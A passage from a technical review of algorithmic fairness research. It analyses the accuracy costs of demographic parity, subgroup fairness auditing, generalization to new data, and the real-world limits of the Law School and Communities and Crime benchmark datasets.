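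added MSE ≥ p(1 − p) × g² / R.

If R is 1, the right side is the increase in error from closing the gap in averages when the model can see the group label. If the features explain only a quarter of the variation in group membership, closing the same gap increases the error by at least four times as much.

In the simulation, dropping X₁ and predicting −X₂ is a simple way to reach parity. This raises the MSE by the average of (2X₁)², which is always 4. The smallest increase in MSE needed to reach parity is therefore between the lower limit and 4.

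| γ | Gap in mean predictions | R | Added MSE with the label | Added MSE without the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 3.88 to 4 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.73 | 2.56 | 3.49 to 4 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Surprisingly, in the first row, where γ = 0.1 and the groups hardly differ, exact parity without the group label loses 100 times as much accuracy as with it. At γ = 0.01 the gap is only 0.04 and the loss is still almost 4, although at exactly zero there is no gap and no loss. As γ shrinks, so does the gap, but each change in a prediction also does less to close it, because people with given features become almost equally common in both groups and changing their predictions moves both group averages by nearly the same amount. These two effects cancel, so the model has to give up almost everything it could learn from X₁ to remove a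 trivial disparity.

Generali Lince and colleagues report that when γ is small, FAUST's predictions collapse towards a constant and its error is high. They attribute this to the lack of a usable signal about group. The problem itself makes the error high, since even a perfect program would have an MSE of about 4.25. It also explains much of the lost variation, because removing X₁ reduces the variance of predictions within each group from about 5 to about 1. It does not explain a complete collapse, because a constant prediction needlessly ignores what X₂ reveals about the outcome and has an MSE of 5.25.

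Estimation error probably explains that part. At γ = 0.01, the groups' true averages for X₁ differ by 0.02. In a sample of 10,000 people, chance alone typically produces a difference of that size in both X₁ and X₂. The sample therefore doesn't show which feature carries the group signal, so a program may suppress both.

The lower limit also contradicts the claim by Generali Lince and colleagues that FAUST without the group label matches the best group-aware trade-off at γ = 0.5. At that setting, closing any given part of the gap in averages adds at least 3.88 times as much MSE without the label as with it. Their own run on 200,000 simulated people is consistent with this limit. FAUST reached near-perfect parity with an MSE of about 4.13, which matches the limit if γ was 0.5 in that run too. A group-aware correction would have had an MSE of 1.25.

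Institutions can avoid most of this cost by not insisting on exact parity. FAUST has a setting, λ, for how heavily to penalize the remaining gap. In a matched pair, it closes a share

λ(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|) / (1 + λ(|Δ₁| + |Δ₂|))

of the distance between the two predictions. With λ at 1, that is 73 percent for people with Δ of 2 and −2/3, but only 4 percent for people with Δ of 0.02 and −0.02. The program leaves predictions nearly unchanged where features reveal almost nothing about the group. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, relax parity differently, by requiring it only at chosen points of the distribution. A school could require, for example, that the same share of each group fall below the score at which it offers extra teaching, and ignore differences elsewhere.

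### How far do the features reveal race in each dataset?

Lahoti and colleagues measured this in 2020 because their method depends on it. The method is meant to help disadvantaged groups without using group labels, even in training. It trains two models against each other. One predicts the outcome, and the other finds combinations of features and outcomes where the first makes many errors and gives those cases more weight. This can help a group only if its members are recognisable from the data.

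On the Law School data, the method slightly improved the ranking of students in the group with the worst results. The chance that the model scored a random positive case above a random negative one rose from 79.0 to 79.8 percent for that group and from 81.3 to 82.3 percent overall, so the group did not catch up.

Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to infer race from the features and the outcome together. It was right 94 percent of the time on the law data, 90 percent on the Adult income data and 61 percent on COMPAS. They concluded that race is easy to identify in the first two datasets. But most people in those datasets are white, so guessing "white" for everyone would be right about 85 percent of the time on Adult and between 84 and 92 percent on the law data, depending on the version. The 94 percent accuracy on the law data could therefore mean that the features reveal a good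 deal about race or very little.

The 2026 results give a better, though indirect, comparison. If a model could infer the group perfectly, correcting with guessed labels would work as well as correcting with real ones. On the crime data, guessed labels come fairly close, with a firm guess leaving 27 percent of the original KS, compared with 17 percent for real labels. On the law data, a firm guess leaves 44 percent, compared with 13 percent for real labels. The features evidently reveal a community's group much better than a student's.

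The added errors also give a rough estimate of R. If the gap is mainly a difference in averages, R is close to the error that parity adds when the model sees the group label, divided by the error it adds when the model doesn't. For the crime data, this ratio is 0.64/0.90 = 0.71 with the linear model, 0.68 with random forests and 0.80 with gradient boosting. For the law data, it is 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, but both added errors are so small and noisy that the estimate is nearly useless. Replacing the 0.03 with its theoretical value, 0.01, would lower the estimate to 0.2.

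This difference arises because a student's record contains only a few grades and test scores, which overlap heavily between racial groups, while a community's record contains more than a hundred census figures, many of them closely tied to segregation. Some of these figures are the racial shares that the group label summarizes. If they stay among the inputs, a "group-unaware" model on the crime data could still reconstruct the label.

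## Do fairness guarantees hold for small subgroups and small samples?

A model can meet a fairness standard for each race and each sex, yet treat one combination of race and sex much worse than the others. Checking many more subgroups during training reduces this problem on the Communities and Crime data, with a moderate loss of accuracy. However, the main experiments measured fairness on the training records. Small subgroups contain so few records that even a real improvement would be hard to confirm on new cases.

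### Fair to each race and each sex, but not to both together

Suppose 400 law students will pass the bar, 100 from each combination of race and sex. This invented table gives the share for whom a model correctly predicts "pass".

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| White | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Both races | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Among students who will pass, the model correctly identifies only half of the black women and white men, compared with 90 percent of the others. Comparing students only by race or only by sex shows no difference.

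In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can arise unintentionally, because a program that must equalize only the totals for each race and each sex will do so in whatever way loses the least accuracy, even if that produces a pattern like the one above.

Requiring fairness for every possible subgroup would be hopeless, because any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can pick out from the protected attributes. They also weight each subgroup by its size. In their experiments the standard is equal false positive rates, which is half of equalized odds. On the crime data, a false positive is a low-crime community that the model labels high-crime, and

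unfairness to a subgroup = (its low-crime communities as a share of all communities) × |its false positive rate − the overall false positive rate|.

A model passes if no subgroup's unfairness exceeds a chosen limit, γ. With γ at 0.005, a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up 10 percent of the data can have a false positive rate up to 5 percentage points from the overall rate. If they make up 1 percent, the difference can be 50 points. Below 0.5 percent, or about 10 communities in this dataset, the limit allows any difference, so the smallest subgroups get no protection. The test gives small subgroups less weight because nobody can estimate a false positive rate reliably from 10 cases.

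### A game between a learner and an auditor

With 18 protected attributes there are far too many subgroups to check one at a time. Kearns and colleagues instead set up a game between two programs. The learner trains classifiers, and the auditor looks for the subgroup with the greatest weighted unfairness. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner trains a new classifier, taking into account the penalties for all the subgroups that the auditor has found so far.
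2. The auditor examines the average behaviour of all the learner's classifiers and picks out the worst-treated subgroup.
3. If that subgroup's unfairness exceeds γ, it adds a penalty to the learner's future costs.

The penalties change how much each mistake counts. Suppose the auditor finds too many false positives in a subgroup that contains 20 percent of all low-crime communities, and the penalty for that subgroup has a weight of 0.5. A false positive inside the subgroup then counts as 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4 ordinary errors, and one outside it counts as 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. The learner can reduce its weighted error total by moving some false positives out of the subgroup.

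The auditor searches for mistreated subgroups by trying to predict, from the racial columns alone, which low-crime communities the learner labels high-crime. If it succeeds, the communities it picks out form a subgroup with an unusual false positive rate. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing is essentially as hard as this kind of learning problem, for which computer scientists expect no fast method that always works. Their auditor uses linear regression as a shortcut. Finding a mistreated subgroup proves that the model is unfair, but one may still exist when the auditor finds none.

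The final model draws one of the learner's classifiers at random for each prediction, so two identical communities can get different labels. The theoretical guarantee is also weak at the settings used in the experiments. Even with perfect searches, unfairness can exceed γ by up to 1/C under the theorem, where C is the largest total penalty. Kearns and colleagues set C to 10, which allows an excess of 0.1. An ordinary classifier on the crime data has an unfairness of only about 0.026, so the evidence that the method works there comes from the experiments.

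### What the game achieves on each dataset

*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on four datasets, including Law School and Communities and Crime. The learner and the auditor each use linear rules, which add up weighted columns and compare the total with a cut-off.

| | Communities and Crime | Law School |
|---|---|---|
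| Records | 1,994 | 2,053 |
| Label | Crime rate in the top 30% | Passes the bar |
| Protected attributes | 18, mostly racial statistics | 4: race, income, age, gender |
| Error of always predicting the commoner label | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Loss of accuracy as γ falls | Small at first, then steep | Roughly constant |
| Does fairness on each attribute separately suffice? | No | Nearly |

The high-crime label uses the 70th percentile instead of the rescaled cut-off of 0.7 that Le Quy and colleagues attribute to Kearns and colleagues. This avoids comparisons as unreliable as the one in Le Quy and colleagues' survey that depends on seven high-crime communities.

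The 18 protected attributes include each racial group's share of residents and its average income, the share of residents who speak English poorly, and the racial make-up of the police force. The police data are missing for most communities. Kearns and colleagues use all 1,994 rows, so they must have filled these gaps somehow, and a subgroup that depends on the police columns may partly reflect which places have police data. A weighted sum of 18 columns can also define a subgroup that matches no recognisable kind of community.

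On the crime data, the method reduced unfairness from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rate rose from 0.12 to 0.16. For a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up 10 percent of the data, these unfairness values correspond to a difference in false positive rates of 26 percentage points before and less than 5 after. The ordinary classifier's error rate is 18 percentage points lower than that of always predicting low crime, and reducing unfairness this much loses 4 of those points, or 22 percent of the improvement. In the original paper, removing all the unfairness that the auditor could detect raised the error rate to about 0.21, losing half of the improvement.

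Kearns and colleagues also trained models to be fair on each protected attribute separately, then used the auditor to check them for subgroup unfairness. On the crime data, these models reduced subgroup unfairness, but by much less than the game did at the same accuracy. On the Law School data, they did almost as well as the game.

It is unclear why the Law School data are different. Kearns and colleagues reject the explanation that four protected attributes leave little room for hidden unfairness, because their version of Adult, the census data on income, has only three and still shows a large difference between the two methods. The form of the classifier is not a sufficient explanation either. A single linear rule adds one effect for race and another for sex, so it cannot easily produce the crosswise pattern in the invented table. But the experiments on Adult also used linear rules, and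 a random mixture of linear rules can produce such a pattern.

The game settled fairly quickly on both datasets. Most runs on the crime data had levelled off after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds, and the law runs also took thousands of rounds. On Adult, error and unfairness were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds.

Kearns and colleagues ran a smaller version of the crime experiment to check whether the auditor was missing anything. It used only two protected attributes, the white and black shares of residents, so they could check every subgroup in a grid of 400. Before any correction, 61 percent of these subgroups had an unfairness above 0.02, and the maximum was 0.028. After 1,301 rounds, none exceeded 0.0028. This is good evidence that the auditor works with two attributes, but 18 attributes define far more subgroups, so a mistreated one could more easily go unnoticed.

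Kearns and colleagues write that the uncorrected classifier had more false positives among communities with many white and few black residents. This is surprising because crime rises with the black share in these data, and all three false positives in the baseline of Le Quy and colleagues were in the black group. Kearns and colleagues may have reversed a sign, which would not affect the size of the improvement.

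### Overlapping groups

*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) distinguishes three ways of forming groups from M yes-or-no attributes. Treating each attribute separately gives 2M groups, such as women or black people. Combining all M attributes gives 2^M groups that do not overlap. Combining any number of the attributes gives 3^M overlapping groups, including all those from the first two methods.

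For the Communities and Crime dataset, Yang and colleagues use 12 racial statistics, each converted to a yes-or-no attribute. These attributes define 24 separate groups, 4,096 full combinations and 531,441 overlapping groups. With only 1,994 communities, more than half of the full combinations must be empty.

They prove that fairness for every full combination of attributes implies fairness for each attribute separately, because the rate for black students, for example, is an average of the rates for black men and black women. The invented table shows that rates can be fair for each attribute separately but unfair for some combinations.

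This result does not carry over to limits that weight groups by size. Suppose 20 separate subgroups each contain 2.5 percent of the cases and have a rate 20 percentage points above the overall rate. Each has an unfairness of 0.025 × 0.20 = 0.005, which is within a limit of 0.005. Together they form half of the population, with an unfairness of 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. An auditor that weights by size must therefore check large groups as well as small ones.

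Yang and colleagues require demographic parity instead of equal false positive rates. They compare two ways of training a fair classifier:

- The plug-in method estimates each case's probability of a positive outcome once, then adjusts the decision rule for each group.
- The reweighting method trains a new classifier in every round, with different weights on the cases.

The plug-in and reweighting methods both gave much better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than adding a fairness penalty to ordinary training. On the crime data, the plug-in method trained in 11.5 seconds, compared with 684 seconds for the reweighting method. But the plug-in method exceeded its fairness limits more often on new data. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors in its estimated probabilities cause this.

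For the crime data, the paper reports results only for the 24 separate groups. It tests overlapping groups on the Law School data, where both of its methods performed about as well as the game between a learner and an auditor developed by Kearns and colleagues. The plug-in method took 18 seconds, reweighting took 49 and the game took 1,674. This test shows that the methods can handle overlapping groups of students, but it provides no evidence about race because the protected attributes were age, gender and family income.

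### Why fairness in training can fail on new data

Kearns and colleagues trained and tested on the same records because they wanted to study how the game behaves, but a lender or police department needs to know how a model treats new cases. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) warn users to expect a model that just meets a fairness limit in training to violate it slightly on new data.

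Overfitting can make a model meet a fairness target for a small subgroup in training but miss it on new data. Suppose a subgroup has 40 low-crime communities in the training data, and a model labels 8 of them high-crime. Its false positive rate is then 20 percent, compared with 10 percent overall. To equalize the rates, the model has to correct 4 of those 8 labels. A linear rule with 122 columns can often do this by fitting quirks of those 4 communities, such as an unusual number of vacant homes in one and an unusual age structure in another. The subgroup's false positive rate falls to 10 percent in training but stays near 20 percent among similar communities outside the training data.

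Kearns and colleagues proved a bound on how far unfairness in a sample can differ from unfairness in the whole population. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

√((complexity of the learner's rules + complexity of the auditor's rules) / number of records).

Complexity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of rule can label in every possible way. For linear rules, it is the number of columns plus one. On the crime data, the learner uses 122 columns and the auditor 18, so their VC dimensions are 123 and 19, which add up to 142. The bound is therefore √(142/1,994), or 0.27, about ten times the unfairness of the uncorrected classifier. Reducing the bound to 0.005 would take 5.7 million communities, far more than the United States has. The Law School data have 10 columns and 4 protected attributes, so the bound is √(16/2,053), or 0.09.

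These figures describe the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues expect models to do considerably better in practice. But since the bound doesn't guarantee results on 1,994 communities, researchers need to test on separate data, and small test sets give imprecise estimates. If a researcher sets aside 400 communities, a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up 10 percent of the data will have about 40 of them in the test set. With a false positive rate of 10 percent, the usual margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With γ at 0.005, the permitted difference for this subgroup is only 5 points, so the test could easily fail a fair model or pass an unfair one.

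Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. If 24 independent groups all had the same true rate, the chance that at least one group's observed rate would differ from it by more than two standard errors is about two in three. Real groups overlap, which changes this probability, but the largest difference observed among many groups will usually be larger than the true difference for that group.

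Cotter and colleagues reduce overfitting by dividing the data between the two players in a similar game. One player fits the model to a training set, and the other sets the penalties using a separate validation set. If the subgroup in the example has a false positive rate of 10 percent in training but still has a rate of 20 percent in validation, its penalty goes up. The validation set determines only one penalty per fairness constraint, so the model has little opportunity to overfit to that set. As a result, the bound they prove on fairness violations does not depend on the model's complexity.

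This approach should help most when a complex model has to meet a few constraints. With 24 groups of communities, there are far fewer penalties than columns, but the advantage would largely disappear with hundreds of thousands of overlapping groups. Splitting the 1,994 communities into training and validation sets also leaves fewer for training. Cotter and colleagues say that their method reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it, because the penalties can still overfit the validation set.

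### How many records are enough?

Generali Lince and colleagues tested how much data their demographic parity program, FAUST, needs when it has no access to the group label. They trained it on samples ranging from 100 records to the full training set and averaged the results over ten random splits.

On the crime data, 100 communities were too few to train on. The dataset has 128 features, so an ordinary linear regression can fit 100 communities almost perfectly while learning very little that applies to other communities. The trade-off between accuracy and fairness was much worse than with the full training set of 1,587 communities, and it varied widely between splits. With 500 communities, the results were close to those from the full set.

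On the Law School data, small samples caused problems mainly when the fairness requirement was already strict. Tightening it further made predictions less accurate but no fairer. The problem disappeared with 10,000 students.

Generali Lince and colleagues conclude that their method is highly robust to estimation error. The result for 500 communities supports this, but only for a comparison between two large groups. A subgroup with 5 percent of the communities has about 25 members in a sample of 500 and about 100 in the entire dataset.

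Sampling error also affects how one should read their main results. Even if a model satisfied demographic parity perfectly, the predictions for two finite groups would differ somewhat by chance. For groups with n_A and n_B members in the test set, the average KS under perfect parity is roughly

0.87 × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B).

| | KS expected by chance | KS left by FAUST without the label | KS left by FAUST with the label |
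|---|---|---|---|
| Law School, about 4,130 test students | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Communities and Crime, about 400 test communities | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.094 | 0.106 |

The range for Communities and Crime covers group splits from 50/50 to 80/20. The KS after FAUST is no larger than one would expect from a perfectly fair model, so these tests show no sign of a remaining gap. They also cannot show which version of FAUST is fairer. The correction that treats its guess of each community's group as certain leaves a larger KS, about 0.17, which chance alone is unlikely to explain.

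### When the population changes

All of these calculations assume that new cases come from the same population as the training data. If the population changes, a model can become unfair even though its predictions for each person stay the same. In the invented table, suppose women come to make up three quarters of the black students who will pass, while the white students who will pass remain evenly divided between men and women. The model then correctly identifies 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60 percent of the black students who will pass and still 70 percent of the white ones, which creates a 10-point gap between the races.

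If the model had recognised 70 percent of the students in each of the four cells, changes in the size of the cells could not have produced a gap. Subgroup fairness therefore protects against such changes, unlike fairness on each attribute separately. A gap could still appear if the students within a cell change, for example because a school starts admitting women with different LSAT scores.

Researchers sometimes change the population themselves. Most law students pass the bar, so Kearns and colleagues randomly removed records until passing and failing were about equally common. In the version of the data that Le Quy and colleagues describe, removing passing students in this way would lower the pass rate from 92 to 59 percent for white students and from 72 to 24 percent for non-white students, widening the gap from 20 percentage points to 35. A model that satisfies demographic parity on the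 balanced sample would generally violate it on a normal class of students.

If passing counts as the positive outcome, balancing the sample by removing students who pass doesn't change false positive rates, because they depend only on students who fail. But it does change each subgroup's weight. A subgroup with a fifth of all failing students has a weight of 0.10 in a balanced sample and 0.022 in the full file, so the same difference in false positive rates counts as 4.5 times as much unfairness in the balanced sample. Values of γ from the two samples are therefore not comparable.

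Two papers from 2020 address changes in the population. Mandal and colleagues, in *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, train classifiers to stay fair when the training records receive different weights, as they would if some kinds of people became more common. Slack and colleagues treat each American state in the Communities and Crime data as a separate task. The dataset averages only about 40 communities per state, and even 100 were too few for FAUST, so a model for one state also has to learn from other states. Some Midwestern states would be especially difficult because Redmond left out many of their communities.

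## What can a good result on these datasets show about real decisions?

An algorithm that removes most of a gap on these two datasets with little loss of accuracy is promising, but that result doesn't show that a law school or police force using it would treat people more fairly. The Law School data leave out every rejected applicant, so researchers can't use them to test an admissions rule. The Communities and Crime data describe how much violence police recorded in a place, which isn't enough to decide what the police should do there. The records in both datasets are also about 30 years old.

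### Applicants missing from the law data

In 2025, 41 percent of black applicants to American law schools received at least one offer, compared with more than three quarters of white applicants, according to AccessLex Institute figures that The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education (2026) published in *Data Reveals Significant Racial Disparities in U.S. Legal Education*. Black people's share fell from 12 percent of applicants to 8 percent of first-year students, while white people's share rose from 43 to 57 percent. An admissions office therefore chooses from a pool with fewer than four white applicants for every black applicant, but a model trained on enrolled students learns from classes with about seven white students for every black student.

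Selection can also distort the relationship between scores and outcomes. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants with the same low LSAT score. In each group, half have strong references, and 80 percent of those would pass the bar, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Law schools admit all the low scorers from B but only those with strong references from A. The records omit references, so they show only that 80 percent of the low scorers admitted from A pass and 60 percent of those from B, although the two groups of applicants were equally likely to pass.

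| Low-scoring applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Share who would pass if admitted | 60% | 60% |
| Number admitted | 50 | 100 |
| Pass rate in the records | 80% | 60% |

A group-aware model trained on these records would predict an 80 percent chance of passing for A and 60 percent for B. Both figures are right for enrolled students, so testing the model on held-out records would reveal no error. But suppose a school used the model to admit every applicant with a predicted chance of at least 70 percent. It would admit all 100 low scorers from A, 40 of whom would fail, and reject all 100 from B, 60 of whom would have passed.

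Because of selection, a fairness correction can increase the error measured on the records while making predictions more accurate on average across all applicants. Demographic parity would move both predictions to 67 percent, the average for enrolled low scorers. This adds 0.009 to the mean squared error on the records, but among all 200 applicants it reduces the average squared distance between the prediction and the true chance of passing from 0.020 to 0.004. Under a different admissions policy, the correction could instead reduce accuracy among applicants by more than the records suggest.

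The real figures show that effects of this kind could be large. Among 2023 graduates, 81 percent of black and 94 percent of white examinees eventually passed the bar, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education. Suppose these rates hold for everyone who receives an offer. In that case, 33 percent of all black applicants (0.41 × 81) would receive an offer and pass. Nobody knows how the other 59 percent would have done, so the pass rate for all black applicants could be anywhere from 33 to 92 percent. If exactly three quarters of white applicants receive an offer, their range is about 71 to 96 percent. The gap among all applicants could therefore be as large as 62 points in favour of white applicants or 22 points in favour of black applicants.

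Neither extreme is believable, because schools mostly reject applicants with weaker credentials. In 2025, fewer than a fifth of black applicants scored 160 or higher on the LSAT (which now runs from 120 to 180), compared with more than 40 percent of white applicants. But narrowing the range requires an assumption about how rejected applicants would have done, and more records of admitted students would not help.

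The data are better suited to decisions about enrolled students, such as whom to offer extra teaching. But a model that predicts bar passage can't be trained on students who leave without a degree. Black and Hispanic students made up a larger share of those who withdrew after one year than of first-year students in the 2024–25 entering class. A programme to prevent dropout would need a model that predicts a different outcome.

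### What a high or low prediction does to people

The same error can help or harm someone depending on the decision.

| Decision | If the prediction is too high | If the prediction is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Admit applicants likely to pass the bar | A student may spend three years and borrow heavily, then fail | An applicant who would have passed loses a place |
| Offer extra teaching to students likely to fail | A struggling student gets no help | A student spends time on classes he or she did not need |
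| Send more patrols where crime is likely to be high | Residents face more stops and arrests than the crime rate warrants | Residents get less protection |
| Fund youth services where crime is likely to be high | The town gets money that another town needed more | A town in need goes without |

In admissions, a prediction that is too high can be especially costly for black students, because they are more likely to borrow and someone who fails the bar still has to repay the loan. In 2020, 87 percent of black law students took out a federal loan, compared with 60 percent of all law students, and 11 percent received a grant from their school, compared with 31 percent overall.

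Schools have their own reasons to worry about predictions that are too high. The American Bar Association (ABA, 2023), which accredits law schools, expects at least 75 percent of a school's graduates who take the bar exam to pass within two years. A school close to that minimum risks its accreditation by admitting students who later fail, but faces no comparable risk from rejecting applicants who would have passed. It therefore has an incentive to set its cut-off higher than applicants would want.

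It is harder to say who needs a prediction from the crime data. Redmond and Baveja wanted police departments to find similar communities and learn from them, which doesn't require a forecast. A department that wants to forecast crime would start with its own recent figures, but the dataset's predictors don't include earlier crime rates. Predictions could be useful for communities whose violent crime rate is missing, but many of those are in the Midwest, so a model trained on the other communities may not work there. Predictions for rejected law school applicants have the same problem.

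Even a perfect forecast would not settle where to send police. Suppose a state has 90 officers to divide between two towns of equal size. The model predicts 800 violent crimes in North, where many residents are black, and 400 in South, where few are. Dividing the officers in proportion to predicted crime gives North 60 and South 30. Enforcing demographic parity would change both predictions to 600, so each town would get 45 officers. Losing 15 officers hurts North's residents if they want more protection, but spares them some stops if police already stop them too often. The predictions and the fairness score are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether parity helps North's residents.

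The number of crimes also differs from the number that an extra officer would prevent. If one more officer would prevent two crimes a year in North and five in South, a state that wanted to minimise violence would send the officer to South, even though South has less crime. Estimating these effects would require records of what happened when police numbers changed, but the Communities and Crime data contain only one year of crime. Each row also covers a whole town, while commanders decide which streets to patrol and at what hours.

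### Bar results 30 years later

The ABA first published official national figures on bar passage by race in June 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bar Exam Race Gap Shown in New Passage Rate Data* (2021). In 2020, 88 percent of white examinees passed on the first attempt, compared with 80 percent of Asian, 78 percent of Native American, 76 percent of Hispanic and 66 percent of black examinees. The ABA now collects these figures from 196 law schools. They are totals for groups of graduates, so nobody can use them to train a model of individual students.

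Many fairness papers combine all non-white students in the Law School data, so comparing the 2020 pass rates with that data requires a combined rate. Black, Hispanic and Asian students made up 8, 14 and 9 percent of law graduates in 2025. Weighting the 2020 pass rates by these shares gives about 75 percent for the three groups together.

| Pass rate | Students who entered in 1991 | Recent examinees |
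|---|---|---|
| White, first attempt | 92% | 88% (2020) |
| Non-white, first attempt | 72% | about 75% (2020, estimated) |
| White, eventually | 97% | 94% (2023 graduates) |
| Black, eventually | 78% | 81% (2023 graduates) |

The gap in eventual pass rates between black and white examinees has narrowed from 19 percentage points to 13, although the bar passage study counted up to five attempts and the modern figures count passes within two years. The first-attempt gap between white and non-white examinees has narrowed from about 20 points to 13, but part of that may come from a different mix of groups within the non-white category. The first-attempt gap between black and white examinees was still 22 points in 2020. A large racial gap in bar results therefore persists, but the old data can't show its present size.

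A model fitted to the old data would also overestimate how many students pass the bar exam today. In the version that Le Quy and colleagues use, 89 percent of students passed on the first attempt, but the national rate in 2025 was 84.1 percent, according to the ABA Journal's *Legal Education*.

The bar exam has also changed. Since 2011, a growing number of states have adopted the Uniform Bar Examination, which lets candidates transfer a score from one state to another. Some jurisdictions have now moved to its successor, the NextGen exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners warns against comparing scores on the two exams because they use different scales (*Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction*, 2026).

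*Examining the Bar Exam*, by Devito, Hample and Lain, is the main recent study of race and bar passage on the UBE. It uses the first-time pass rates of each law school's graduates in each UBE jurisdiction. Schools that had enrolled a larger share of black or Hispanic students had lower pass rates three years later. The association persisted after adjusting for college grades, LSAT scores, region and the school's tier, and was statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

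Devito and colleagues believe the exam is biased, but their data describe schools, not individual examinees, so they cannot show that black or Hispanic graduates do worse than white classmates with the same credentials. A school's median LSAT score does not show how far its weaker students are below the median. Suppose examinees with a score of 155 have an 85 percent chance of passing and those with 148 have a 70 percent chance, whatever their race. A school where everyone scored 155 would have a pass rate of 85 percent, while one where 60 percent scored 155 and 40 percent scored 148 would have the same median but a pass rate of 79 percent. If schools with more minority students tend to have a wider spread of scores, the study would find an association between minority enrollment and pass rates even if the exam were unbiased.

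Devito and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit and call for a study of individual students. The bar passage study covers individual students, but they took a different exam in the 1990s.

### How researchers choose and prepare their data

Fabris and colleagues documented 226 datasets in their survey of fairness articles. More than 100 of these datasets appeared in only one article, while nine appeared in ten or more. They describe a "documentation debt" that arises because some datasets are poorly documented and because researchers overlook good documentation for others. For instance, many papers compare men and women in the German Credit dataset, although an existing correction explains that its columns do not reliably record sex.

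*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) examined the Adult dataset, which more than 300 fairness papers had used. The task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In 1994, $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall but the 88th among black people, so a model could be right about most black people by predicting a low income. A standard logistic regression was right 91 percent of the time for black people and 85 percent overall.

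Ding and colleagues traced the original census records, which include exact incomes, and varied the income threshold. Reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Conclusions from Adult about how much fairness reduces accuracy therefore depend partly on its income threshold. The same concern applies to the crime data, where researchers disagree about which communities to call high-crime.

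They also built replacement datasets from newer census surveys. These include five prediction tasks and cover every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. On the income task, the same correction for demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and by close to 5 percent in others. A model that achieved parity in one state often violated it in another. Disparities were much more stable over time, but five years of stability is weak evidence that results from the 1990s still apply.

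How researchers prepare a dataset can matter as much as which dataset they choose. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 experiments in 142 papers. For half of the 262 experiments that involved prediction, the papers did not clearly state which features were used. Only 39 percent of all the experiments came with source code.

To see whether such details matter, Simson and colleagues took nine papers that used a dataset on telephone marketing by a Portuguese bank. Between them, the papers prepared the data in seven different ways. The team trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by accuracy (F1 score) and fairness (equalized odds). The average correlation between rankings from different versions was 0.75 for accuracy and 0.04 for fairness, so the fairest model on one version could be among the least fair on another.

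Some of this instability is unsurprising, because some versions compare age groups and others compare occupations or marital status, and a model can be fair across age groups but not across occupations. It still undermines any paper that claims to have found the fairest method on "the Bank data" without specifying the version. The Law School data also have many versions, so papers that use them can make the same mistake.

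A year later, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Bias Begins with Data*. They assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets that includes two versions each of Law School and Communities and Crime. They combined the datasets with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases, then trained seven fairness methods and an ordinary model five times on each, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently best. In many cases, a method changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01.

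The characteristic that mattered for every method was how well the other features predict the protected attribute. This fits the results for group-unaware correction on the law and crime data.

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a widely used correction, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, on data from seven sources. The correction reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, and increased it in 3 of 4 cases where it started below 5 points. Most of the 5 failures in the first set came from groups with fewer than 30 test records, and without those groups the correction reduced the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The increases in the second set are not very alarming, because a gap that starts at half a point has little room to shrink and can easily grow by chance.

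Narla tested the same Law School file twice, once with race among the model's inputs and once without. With gradient boosting, correction cut the gap from 35 points to 3 in one test and from 34 to 1 in the other, so including race made little difference. Correction also lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 91 percent to about 77 percent. Predicting "pass" for everyone satisfies demographic parity perfectly and is right about 89 percent of the time. The corrected model did worse because the program set cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy. Narla acknowledges that the measured loss of accuracy includes the effect of this change. Narla's paper and *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also still mislabel these records as admission data.

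Adult and German Credit are still the most common datasets in research on fair software, according to *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025). Benchmarks outside fairness research have similar problems. *TabArena* (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmark studies of tabular data and kept only 51. One requirement was that each dataset represent a realistic task that someone would want to solve.

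### What the datasets are good for

A defender of the Law School and Communities and Crime data can reply that a benchmark need not represent a real decision, just as engineers can test a car engine on a stationary stand. Ding and colleagues similarly offer their own census data for comparing algorithms, not for studying inequality in employment or housing. On this view, it doesn't matter that no school needs to predict college grades from later bar results, provided the task is hard in the same ways as real tasks.

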